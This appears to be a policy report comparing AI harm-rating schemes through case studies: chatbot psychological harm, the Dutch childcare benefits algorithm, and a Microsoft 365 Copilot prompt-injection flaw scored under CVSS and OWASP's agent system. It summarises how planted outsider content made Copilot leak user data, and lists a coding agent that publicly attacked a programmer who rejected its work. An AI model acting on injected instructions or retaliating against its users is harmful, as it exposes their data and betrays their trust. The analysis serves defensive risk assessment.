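An incident has three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed. A discarded incident may still be terrible for the people involved.

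| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
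| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

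The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage. For each incident, the researchers varied some facts, such as the number of countries involved, to see when the outcome would change.

The psychological harm case was much harder to escalate. It covered OpenAI's estimate of how many users were in distress, along with reported hospitalisations and deaths. No single conversation was severe enough to escalate, so the case qualified only because the fourth criterion let the researchers assess many conversations as a group.

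Even then, it scored level 3 in several categories of harm and level 4 in none, as did the images made with Grok. The scale had no way to combine the level 3 scores, and its descriptions didn't fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well. Gomez and colleagues still report that the group's overall severity was high enough to escalate. But their rule requires level 4, so it seems they escalated because they judged the harms together to be worse than any one score showed.

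I think that judgment was reasonable, because a person who loses their savings, health and family in one delusional episode is worse off than someone who loses only one of these. But adding the scores wouldn't work, because the levels are ordinal and one person's breakdown may appear under several categories. A scale's designers could instead write an explicit rule, such as moving a case up one level when it reaches level 3 in three separate categories, though they would still have to justify choosing three.

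### Why rules miss cumulative harm

Cumulative harm can build up across many people or in one person over months of conversation. Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that cause under-detection, and the second and fourth in this list matter most for cumulative harm:

- Rules often wait for confirmed harm even when the danger is clear beforehand. A developer may see a model help someone with a weapon but never learn what the person did next. Health authorities, by contrast, must report a single case of smallpox immediately.
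- Rules assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and each might score only level 2 or 3. EU financial regulation already requires firms to combine computer failures that have the same root cause.
- Some legal thresholds are hard to apply. The EU AI Act doesn't give developers a measurable test for "serious harm to a person's health", while SB 53's numbers are clear but very high. The EU's financial rules use more practical measures, such as a failure that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.
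- Rules expect an event with a beginning and an end. Psychological harm from chatbots is what Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition", which continues at a low level across a large population.

They also argue that better thresholds won't help without agreed definitions of harm and the data to apply them. AI companies hold most of the data on early warning signs but have the least incentive to report them. Companies may already estimate a user's age or look for signs of mental illness, yet severity scales usually ignore how vulnerable the victim was.

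The study covers only ten incidents, most of them prominent, so it can't show how many trivial cases the criteria would escalate by mistake. The people who designed the criteria also chose and scored the incidents, and nobody independent checked whether other assessors would reach the same outcomes. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that others might judge some cases differently and recommend exercises with a wider group. The findings about the laws are stronger than the scores, because anyone can check whether SB 53 lets officials combine separate incidents.

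### Did the chatbot cause it?

All of these ratings depend on whether the AI contributed to the harm. If ChatGPT had no part in a suicide, the death is just as severe, but it isn't an AI incident. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, but Gomez and colleagues conclude that this can't be answered for a single conversation when the harm is psychological.

A chatbot's role in a user's harm is harder to judge when the user was already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Although he was already ill, ChatGPT may have made his illness worse. A court can at least examine the full conversations and hear from doctors who know the patient.

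Failing to prevent a death also differs from encouraging it. The stress test discarded the school shooting because ChatGPT was only a possible way to detect the danger. By the same reasoning, an assessor might discard a suicide if the only complaint was that the chatbot didn't do enough to stop it. That seems too strict when the chatbot was talking to the person on the night of the death. Device regulators can treat a missed sepsis alert as a reportable cause of a death, even though it too only failed to prevent the death.

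Incident databases can't settle such questions, because they rely largely on public reports. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents in which AI plausibly harmed children or put them at credible risk. It avoids causal claims because some reports are much more detailed than others.

### Watching for changes in the rate

Gomez and colleagues propose a way to monitor harm without determining the cause of every case. Banks expect some fraud, so they track their losses and investigate when they exceed a set limit. AI companies could similarly report when signs of psychological harm become unusually common or severe, or shift towards a particular group.

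This would take three steps. Companies would first agree on categories, since OpenAI counts signs of psychosis and suicidal intent while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", and the two overlap only partly. They would then measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, someone would set the levels that trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues warn that if companies skip the first two steps, each will choose its own baseline.

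A change in the rate could also provide evidence about cause, without anyone having to prove what caused a particular person's illness. If signs of delusion rose among users who received a model update but stayed level among similar users who hadn't received it yet, the update would be a likely cause.

But total harm can grow even as the rate of harm falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which uses chatbots and self-harm as a case study, separates how harmful a system is from how much people use it. Suppose that 0.10% of 500 million users show signs of crisis, and a year later 0.07% of 900 million do. The number of users showing signs of crisis has risen from 500,000 to 630,000, even though the rate has fallen by 30%.

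A company could also change its reported rate by changing how it detects distress, and OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. Running the old and new methods on the same conversations would show how much of a change in the rate came from the new method.

A rate that is too high from the start is a harder problem. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal intent every week, an alarm that responds only to changes won't go off. Gomez and colleagues would partly address this by also letting fixed thresholds trigger a report. Regulators would then have to decide how much harm is tolerable, and they would need better evidence than OpenAI has published of how much ChatGPT causes.

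## A decision system discriminates

Tens of thousands of parents came forward in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in 2021. The tax authority had used software that treated applicants as riskier if they weren't Dutch citizens. The EU AI Act would put that software in at least its high-risk tier, while frontier developers' policies and the US state frontier laws wouldn't rate the failure at all.

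### What happened to the families

The Dutch government pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income families. It pays in advance and later reclaims anything it has overpaid. In 2013, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to find applications that were likely to be wrong. The process went roughly like this:

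1. The model gave each application a risk score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. The model also adjusted itself as it learned from past cases.
2. If the score was high, the authority suspended the family's payments and an official reviewed the application. The official couldn't see why the score was high.
3. The official asked for more evidence, often without explaining what was wrong. A missing signature was enough for the authority to reclaim everything the family had received.
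4. If a family labelled as fraudulent owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the family repay in instalments.

Families could easily owe tens of thousands of euros. Low-income families often owed the most, because they had received the most. Some went bankrupt or lost their homes, and some couples divorced under the strain.

The model selected people of foreign descent far more often than others. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, gives an odds ratio of 8.39 for 2014 and 5.74 for 2018. If the model had selected 1% of other applicants in 2014, for example, it would have selected about 7.8% of those of foreign descent. The citizenship factor probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens. Other factors more common among them, such as low income, may explain some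 of it.

The number of victims is disputed. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward. But Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), citing the newspaper NRC, reports that the finance ministry wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims and paid each €30,000 or more. The ministry replied that it couldn't draw a conclusion without reassessing every file.

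Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, alongside harsh repayment rules and officials who ignored warnings. Those rules would have ruined families even if the authority had picked them at random. A rater has to decide whether to count only the unequal selection or also what happened to the people selected. Counting both makes more sense, because a high score led directly to the suspension of payments and exposed the family to everything that followed.

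Some of the harm has lasted for years. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that some affected families had children taken into care, and that a promised review of all those cases is not going ahead for now. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti ask the government about a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. The government wants to make an offer by the end of 2027 to everyone entitled to extra compensation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of the claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675.

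One official body, the Dutch data protection authority, did judge how serious the failure was. It concluded in 2020 that the tax office had "set up and used" the whole system in a discriminatory way (AP, 2020). In 2021 it fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for breaking the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*, the authority found the breach so severe that it set aside its fining policy, which normally limits fines to €1 million per breach.

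### The AI Act's tiers

The EU AI Act's four tiers can overlap, since a high-risk system may also have transparency duties.

| Tier | What is in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work | A ban |
| High-risk | Certain regulated products, and the uses listed in Annex III | Risk management, data checks, human oversight and other duties |
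| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes and some other systems | People must know that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Everything else | Spam filters, for example | Few or no specific duties |

The first eight bans took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law. The ninth, on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect this month.

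A sepsis model is high-risk because it is a regulated product. The Dutch model would be high-risk under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Its essential services section covers systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The duties for Annex III systems apply from December 2, 2027, as Cuatrecasas notes. They include checking training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, a check that might have exposed the problem with the citizenship factor before any family lost money.

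The Act comes closest to explaining what makes a use high-risk in Article 7, which sets out what the Commission must consider before adding to the list. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the current text, the criteria include:

- how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- whether it would fall disproportionately on a particular group;
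- whether people depend on the outcome and can't realistically opt out;
- whether they are in a weaker position than the organisation using the system;
- how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome.

The Dutch families would fare badly on all five criteria. They needed the money, couldn't choose another tax authority and often couldn't find out what they had done wrong. Under the Act, the Commission also may not treat harm to fundamental rights as easy to reverse. But the Act doesn't weight the criteria or set levels for them, so they guide a political decision rather than produce a rating.

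The Act might even prohibit the Dutch model. Its ban on social scoring covers systems that classify people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Taking back years of benefits over a missing signature was disproportionate. The tax authority could argue that the model scored only applications for one benefit, and that the repayment rules caused the disproportionate treatment. Both readings are reasonable. The Act's ban on predicting crime solely from a person's profile fits less well, because the model looked for incorrect applications, many of which contained only honest mistakes.

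The choice of tier matters because a high-risk system is legal if its provider and user follow the rules. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism wants to go further and has urged the government to stop using large-scale data analysis to profile people for fraud.

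### When a provider exempts its own system

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk tier. Under Article 6(3), it isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider makes that judgement itself. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type.
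- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions and doesn't replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating an applicant's documents.

The tax authority might have tried to use the last condition, since an official reviewed each application the model flagged. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates or predicts things about them from personal data. The Dutch model did this, and so does most software that ranks job applicants.

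The 2026 amendment to the Act kept the exemption. The Commission had proposed that providers who use it no longer have to register their systems in an EU database, but the European Parliament and the member states kept the requirement and simplified what providers have to enter. A provider must also write down its assessment before selling the system, but only has to show the assessment to the authorities if they ask.

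Keeping the register was the right decision, because providers can avoid a lot of work by deciding that their own products aren't high-risk. Without a register, regulators wouldn't know which companies to ask. The Act required guidelines by February 2, 2026, with practical examples of which systems are high-risk, but the Commission still had only a draft when the amendment came out in July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

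### A lawsuit over hiring software

In the US, people who think software has discriminated against them mostly rely on older discrimination laws. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success, and he alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

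In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025, she gave preliminary permission for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

One rejection is usually a small harm, and an applicant can't tell from it whether age played a part. But Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. If 1 in 1,000 of those rejections were unlawful, there would be 1.1 million unlawful rejections. The harm is cumulative, and the victims can see it only by comparing their results with other people's.

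Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies software that filters or ranks job applicants as high-risk, whether or not it discriminates. American discrimination law has no such tier. A court decides whether the employer or its agent broke the law, and considers the severity of the harm mainly when deciding how much they must pay.

### When discrimination is a serious incident

Read literally, the Act's definition of a serious incident covers any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a provider would have to report even a single unlawful rejection.

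The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't accept that reading. It would limit reports to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives three examples:

- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender;
- a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods or whose names come from a certain region;
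- a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people from particular ethnic backgrounds.

The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. California's officials had the same worry about minor security breaches.

The Dutch case would almost certainly be large enough. The data protection authority found that the tax authority had broken the GDPR, so the case also involved a breach of EU law. A claim under the EU's racial equality directive would be less certain, because that directive doesn't cover unequal treatment based on nationality.

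But the draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, which could exclude systems that discriminate by design. The Dutch model used citizenship because the tax authority had included it, so in that respect the model worked as planned. The Commission probably doesn't mean to exclude deliberate discrimination, since its three examples would cover such systems. The final guidance should state directly that deliberate discrimination is covered.

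Another difficulty is that the tax authority would have to report itself. The Act treats a public body that develops a system for its own use as the provider, and Article 73 puts the reporting duty on providers. For years the tax authority wouldn't explain its decisions even to the parents they affected. If it did report, the supervising authority would have to pass the information to the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. However, the case seems more likely to come out through a complaint from a parent or a journalist.

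DLA Piper's complaint that many of the terms are vague applies strongly here. The draft gives no number for "large scale" and no measure of a significant interference. A company whose hiring tool rejected 200 women unfairly wouldn't know whether it had to report. Courts can also take years to decide whether someone has infringed a right, but the provider normally has only 15 days to report.

The Commission could make the test easier by adopting a measure of unequal results. US agencies adopted one for hiring in 1978. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of an adverse effect if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 10% of male applicants and 7% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7 and the employer should investigate. A provider can calculate this ratio in an afternoon, though it can't prove discrimination.

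### The two-day deadline

A provider has only two days to report a serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement", which the Act defines as a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests across borders. A breach seems to qualify if it harms people in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company responsible is based. It also seems to qualify if the same operator commits breaches with common features in at least three member states at the same time.

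The Dutch scandal was confined to one country, so it wouldn't qualify however many families it ruined. A hiring tool that discriminated in Spain, Italy and Poland at once might qualify with far fewer victims. Even that isn't certain, because the Commission's draft lists environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions as examples of collective interests, but not equal treatment. Like the other deadlines in Article 73, the shorter deadline probably reflects the need for a quick response, since several national authorities would have to coordinate.

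### Rating each right separately

Some organisations, including public bodies, will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The European Commission has consulted on a questionnaire for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

A more detailed method exists for researchers who apply for EU funding. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a note that an outside expert prepared for the Commission's research ethics team. The note's method rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, taking into account how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to repair. The method doesn't combine these ratings into an overall score, and the note states that it isn't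 official EU guidance.

This method would probably give the Dutch model a very high rating for non-discrimination and at least a high one for data protection. The model posed much less risk to freedom of expression, for example, and averaging the ratings would let a low rating there offset the very high one. It therefore makes sense to keep the ratings separate. However, separate ratings make it hard to compare two systems when one is worse for privacy and the other for equal treatment.

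### NIST's two approaches

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) divides harm into harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to a person's civil liberties, rights or economic opportunity, and discrimination against a group, which clearly covers the Dutch case. But the framework has no levels of severity, so the Dutch tax authority could have followed it, set its own risk tolerance and concluded that the risk was acceptable.

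NIST's older documents on computer security do set severity levels. FIPS 199, a 2004 standard for US federal agencies, has three: low for a "limited" adverse effect, moderate for a "serious" one and high for a "severe or catastrophic" one. SP 800-30, NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment, has five, from very low to very high. The top level is for multiple severe or catastrophic effects on organisations, individuals or the country.

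Neither document was written to rate discrimination. FIPS 199 rates what could happen if information leaked, became unreliable or became unavailable. The Dutch model did harm without being hacked, so strictly speaking FIPS 199 does not rate the failure.

If someone used its levels anyway, the scandal would reach the top level more easily because of what it cost the government than because of what it did to the families. For harm to individuals, the high level refers to deaths and life-threatening injuries. Significant harm short of that is moderate, so a family losing its home would count as moderate. But "major financial loss" to the organisation is also high, and the Dutch state has had to pay tens of thousands of people at least €30,000 each. SP 800-30 would probably rate the case high or very high, since it also considers effects on the country, and the scandal brought down a government.

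### Why frontier rules leave discrimination out

The rating in the first row of this table is an official judgement. The others come from applying the published texts as if the model were in use today and all the rules were in force.

| Scheme | The Dutch benefits model |
|---|---|
| Dutch data protection authority | Severe enough to set aside its usual fining policy |
| EU AI Act, use tier | High-risk, perhaps prohibited |
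| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably yes |
| EU AI Act, widespread infringement | No, because it happened in one country |
| OECD definitions | Serious AI incident |
| NIST's AI framework | A recognised harm, but no level |
| NIST's security levels, by analogy | Moderate or high in FIPS 199; high or very high in SP 800-30 |
| Frontier developers' policies | No rating |
| State frontier laws | No rating |

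The last two rows reflect the type of harm and system involved, not the amount of money. Compensation of €30,000 each for 42,000 parents would come to €1.26 billion, which is more than the state laws' threshold of $1 billion. But those laws apply only to frontier models, and they require property damage from a single incident, caused in one of a few listed ways such as a cyberattack. A fairly simple scoring model in a tax office meets none of these conditions. Even if the tax office had used a frontier model, the failure would fall outside the capability thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because none of them concerns discrimination.

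These rules address catastrophes, so it is reasonable that they leave out discrimination. A capability threshold is a poor tool against discrimination anyway, because a model needs hardly any ability to treat people unfairly. Developers also test their models for bias under other policies, and employers and governments already have to obey discrimination law.

The objection is that this makes violations of rights look minor. Someone who took the Preparedness Framework's definition of "severe harm" as a general one would conclude that the Dutch families weren't severely harmed. Ratings also affect how a company divides its attention. A danger with a threshold gets its own tests, a review by senior managers and sometimes a pause in development. Work on other dangers has to fit into whatever time is left.

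The frontier policies mostly need clearer wording. A company could write "catastrophic harm" where it means thousands of deaths, and state that harms outside the policy may still be serious.

The objection is stronger against the Commission's draft guidance, because the EU AI Act does cover rights. Under the draft, harm to health can be serious if it puts one person in hospital, but an infringement of rights must always be large-scale. The Commission also wants assessors to consider scale in general. If a system discriminated against a single parent and she lost her home as a result, the infringement of her rights wouldn't meet that large-scale test. The Commission could still keep out trivial reports if it required either many victims or a grave loss to one person.

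## A security flaw in an AI assistant

A security flaw can be rated critical without harming anyone, yet several schemes would not rate the Dutch benefits model, which harmed thousands of families.

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can draw on a worker's emails and documents. The flaw let content from an outsider make Copilot reveal the user's information. The security company Aim Security found it, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft called the flaw critical but said that nobody had exploited it and that it was already fixed.

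Microsoft gave the flaw a vulnerability score of 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 (high). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in an online database of flaws, lists both scores and the choices behind them.

### How the score works

Both scores use version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An analyst makes eight choices about the flaw, assuming a reasonable worst case, and the specification from FIRST assigns a fixed number to most of them. The first four choices measure how easy the attack is (exploitability). The fifth, scope, is whether the damage spreads to something under a different set of access controls. The last three measure the impact on confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it accurate) and availability (keeping the system running).

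| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Attack complexity | Low (0.77) | Low (0.77) |
| Privileges the attacker needs | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Action needed from a user | None (0.85) | None (0.85) |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality impact | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Integrity impact | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Availability impact | None (0) | None (0) |

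The calculation has three steps:

1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. This is the maximum, because the flaw has the worst value on all four metrics.
2. The three impacts combine into one number. For the NVD, it is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56. For Microsoft, it is 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568.
3. The last step depends on scope. If scope is unchanged, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and adding exploitability gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. If scope has changed, a different formula applies: 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.72. Adding exploitability and multiplying by 1.08 gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

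These odd constants come from fitting a formula to expert opinion. A committee at FIRST sorted real flaws into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until its results roughly matched those ratings. They accepted errors of up to half a point. For example, FIRST says a combination the experts would call "high" may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Microsoft's 9.3 is at the top of that range, so the experts might have called the flaw high.

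### Why Microsoft and the NVD disagree

The whole difference comes from scope and integrity. Recalculating the score with each combination gives:

| | No integrity impact | Low integrity impact |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The flaw is critical only if Microsoft is right about both.

Microsoft has the better case on scope. FIRST treats a database as part of an application if only that application uses it, but people also use their emails and documents without Copilot, so these count as separate from it. A defender of the NVD's rating could reply that Copilot and the documents are both part of Microsoft 365 and follow the same access rules, so the damage never crossed a security boundary.

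Based on public information, the NVD has the better case on integrity, because the official description mentions only disclosing information, not changing it. Microsoft knows its own system better and may have had a reason that it didn't publish. If each is right where its case is stronger, the score is 8.6, which is rated high.

Microsoft also recorded that no working attack code was available, an official fix existed, and the flaw was confirmed. FIRST calls these temporal metrics because they can change. Applying them to the base score gives 9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04, which rounds up to 8.1. With the fix in place, Microsoft's values therefore rate the flaw as high rather than critical. Most people never see the lower score because organisations usually publish only the base score.

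Second ratings like the NVD's are becoming rarer. NIST (2026) announced in April that the NVD would no longer routinely score a flaw that already has a score from whoever submitted it. The decision is understandable, since submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, but the submitter is often the company that made the product. Microsoft rated this flaw more harshly than the NVD did, but other companies may be less strict with themselves.

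### Microsoft's severity classes

Microsoft also sorts flaws into classes of its own: critical, important, moderate and low. In August 2023, it announced classes for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). For prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions that change what a model does, Microsoft rates the result:

| What the attacker can do | Class |
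|---|---|
| Take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks at least once | Important |
| Influence the model's answer and nothing more | None; a "content-related issue" |

The Copilot flaw is critical under this table, the same class Microsoft gave it. If the attack had needed a click, the class would have dropped to important and Microsoft's CVSS score from 9.3 to 8.2, even though the victim would have lost the same files. "Severity" in CVSS and in Microsoft's classes therefore includes both how easy an attack is and how bad the harm would be.

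A company's severity class for a flaw can differ widely from the flaw's CVSS score. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53774, as critical in Microsoft's classes, with a CVSS score of 7.5 (high). INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53774* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 6.5 (medium).

The classes also reflect Microsoft's position as a business. Microsoft rates copying a highly confidential model through its answers as critical. It rates working out a confidential fact about a person from the model's training data as only important, and working out whether someone's record was in that data as at most moderate. If the data came from an HIV clinic, revealing that a patient's record was in it could harm the patient more than the loss of a model would. Microsoft describes the table as guidelines, so its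 staff could rate such a case higher.

### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its reasoning is that the same flaw is more dangerous in an agent that can act on its own than in a program that only displays a report. Version 0.8 from OWASP starts with the CVSS score and adds part of the gap between that score and 10:

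AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factors ÷ 10) × threat] × mitigation

The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, including autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to change its own code. The threat number is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. The mitigation number runs from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

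The Copilot flaw's published scores are not enough to properly calculate its AIVSS score. OWASP requires a CVSS version 4.0 score and tells assessors not to use version 3.1, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the 4.0 score as "pending analysis".

To illustrate the formula with an invented score, suppose the flaw scored 8.5 under version 4.0 and someone had demonstrated an attack. An assistant that only finds and summarises documents might get 3 points out of 10 for the agent factors, which gives 8.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 0.97 = 8.9, or high. An agent that also sends emails and edits files without asking might get 9 points and score 9.8, or critical. Strong protection would reduce the first assistant's score from 8.9 to 6.0, or medium.

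Distinguishing between the two assistants also helps an organisation choose a remedy. When most of a score comes from the agent factors, OWASP advises limiting what the agent can do, since fixing the technical flaw alone won't help much.

The formula is harder to defend. It adds ten ordinal ratings with equal weight, even though OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores because they are ordinal. Long-term memory therefore counts as much as the power to act without human approval. OWASP also acknowledges that the 0.67 is provisional and needs checking against real cases.

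### The Copilot flaw under the other schemes

The first two ratings in this table are official or come from the company. The others come from applying the published texts.

| Scheme | The Copilot flaw |
|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 9.3, critical (Microsoft); 7.5, high (NVD) |
| Microsoft's AI classes | Critical |
| EU AI Act | Not a serious incident |
| State frontier laws | Not a critical safety incident |
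| Frontier developers' policies | No capability threshold |
| OECD definitions | Perhaps an AI hazard |

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident must have led to harm, so the flaw doesn't qualify if nobody exploited it. If someone had used it to steal patients' records from a hospital, the theft might have met the definition by infringing EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The theft would not have changed the flaw's CVSS base score of 9.3.

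The flaw doesn't reach a capability threshold because it was a weakness in how Copilot handled content from outsiders, not an ability of the model. A much less capable model could have the same weakness, and a more capable one might resist the attack better.

The different kinds of rating can still apply to one chain of events. Each software flaw that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face breach could have had its own CVSS score, but none would have measured the whole breach.

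### Why a harmful answer often gets no score

NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* explains that a flaw shouldn't be in the catalogue unless it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability, the same three properties that NIST's FIPS 199 uses. Copilot could tell a manager that women make worse engineers, and the manager could reject a job applicant because of it, without any secret leaking, any file being altered or the service going down. The biased answer would therefore have no entry and no score.

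In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually manipulates an assistant into giving inaccurate answers. OWASP counts this as a small loss of integrity and gives it a CVSS score of 2.1, which the agent factors raise to 7.1. Treating inaccurate answers as a loss of integrity is reasonable, since FIRST's definition of integrity includes the "veracity of information". But if the assistant gave the same answers without any attacker, most security teams would call it a quality problem, not a vulnerability.

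Microsoft excludes even some answers that an attacker has manipulated. It assesses "content-related issues" separately, under its principles for responsible AI, and its table gives them no severity class. It makes sense for a different team to handle them, since security engineers have no special skill in judging discrimination or advice about suicide. But as with capability thresholds, problems without a rating may get less attention.

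### Deciding what to fix first

The NVD describes CVSS as "not a measure of risk" but lists deciding which flaws to fix first as one of its main uses. For a company with 500 unfixed flaws and time to fix 20 this week, using a rough score is better than choosing arbitrarily. Microsoft similarly bases advice on its general severity classes, telling customers to install important updates "at the earliest opportunity" but only to consider moderate ones.

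Customers couldn't use the Copilot score in this way, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its own servers and they had nothing to install. VPN Central's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data* reports that Microsoft now publishes some significant cloud flaws purely for transparency. Customers can still use such scores to judge how risky a product has been.

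A forecast can also mislead people who don't check whether a flaw has been fixed. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. In November 2026, GCVE showed a 7% chance for the Copilot flaw, higher than for about 94% of flaws, although Microsoft had fixed it more than a year earlier.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded three judgements about the Copilot flaw instead of a score: nobody was known to be exploiting it, attackers could automate the attack, and the technical impact was "total". This format makes it easier to see why a flaw is urgent. OWASP is working on a similar method for AI agents.

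None of these ratings measures harm to people. FIRST puts the number of customers, the money lost and any threat to life outside the scope of version 3.1. A flaw that exposes one small firm's lunch orders can therefore get the same base score as one that exposes the addresses of people hiding from violent partners.

Version 4.0 only partly accounts for safety. SecurityWeek reports that it added safety metrics to two optional groups. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* explains that one group doesn't affect the score. Organisations can use the other to adjust the score for their own systems. A water company could raise the score of a flaw that threatens its customers, but the base score that everyone else sees would stay the same.

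In one of OWASP's examples, false data leads an AI agent to shut down a city's water supply, and the flaw gets a CVSS version 4.0 base score of 6.9, or medium. In another, a compromised piece of software lets an attacker take over the computer that an agent runs on, and the flaw scores 9.3, or critical. The water flaw scores lower partly because the attacker needs access to the local network and high privileges. OWASP's agent factors raise its score to 9.2, but the increase is based on what the agent can do rather than on the harm to the city.

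## Where the ratings part, and how consistently each scheme is applied

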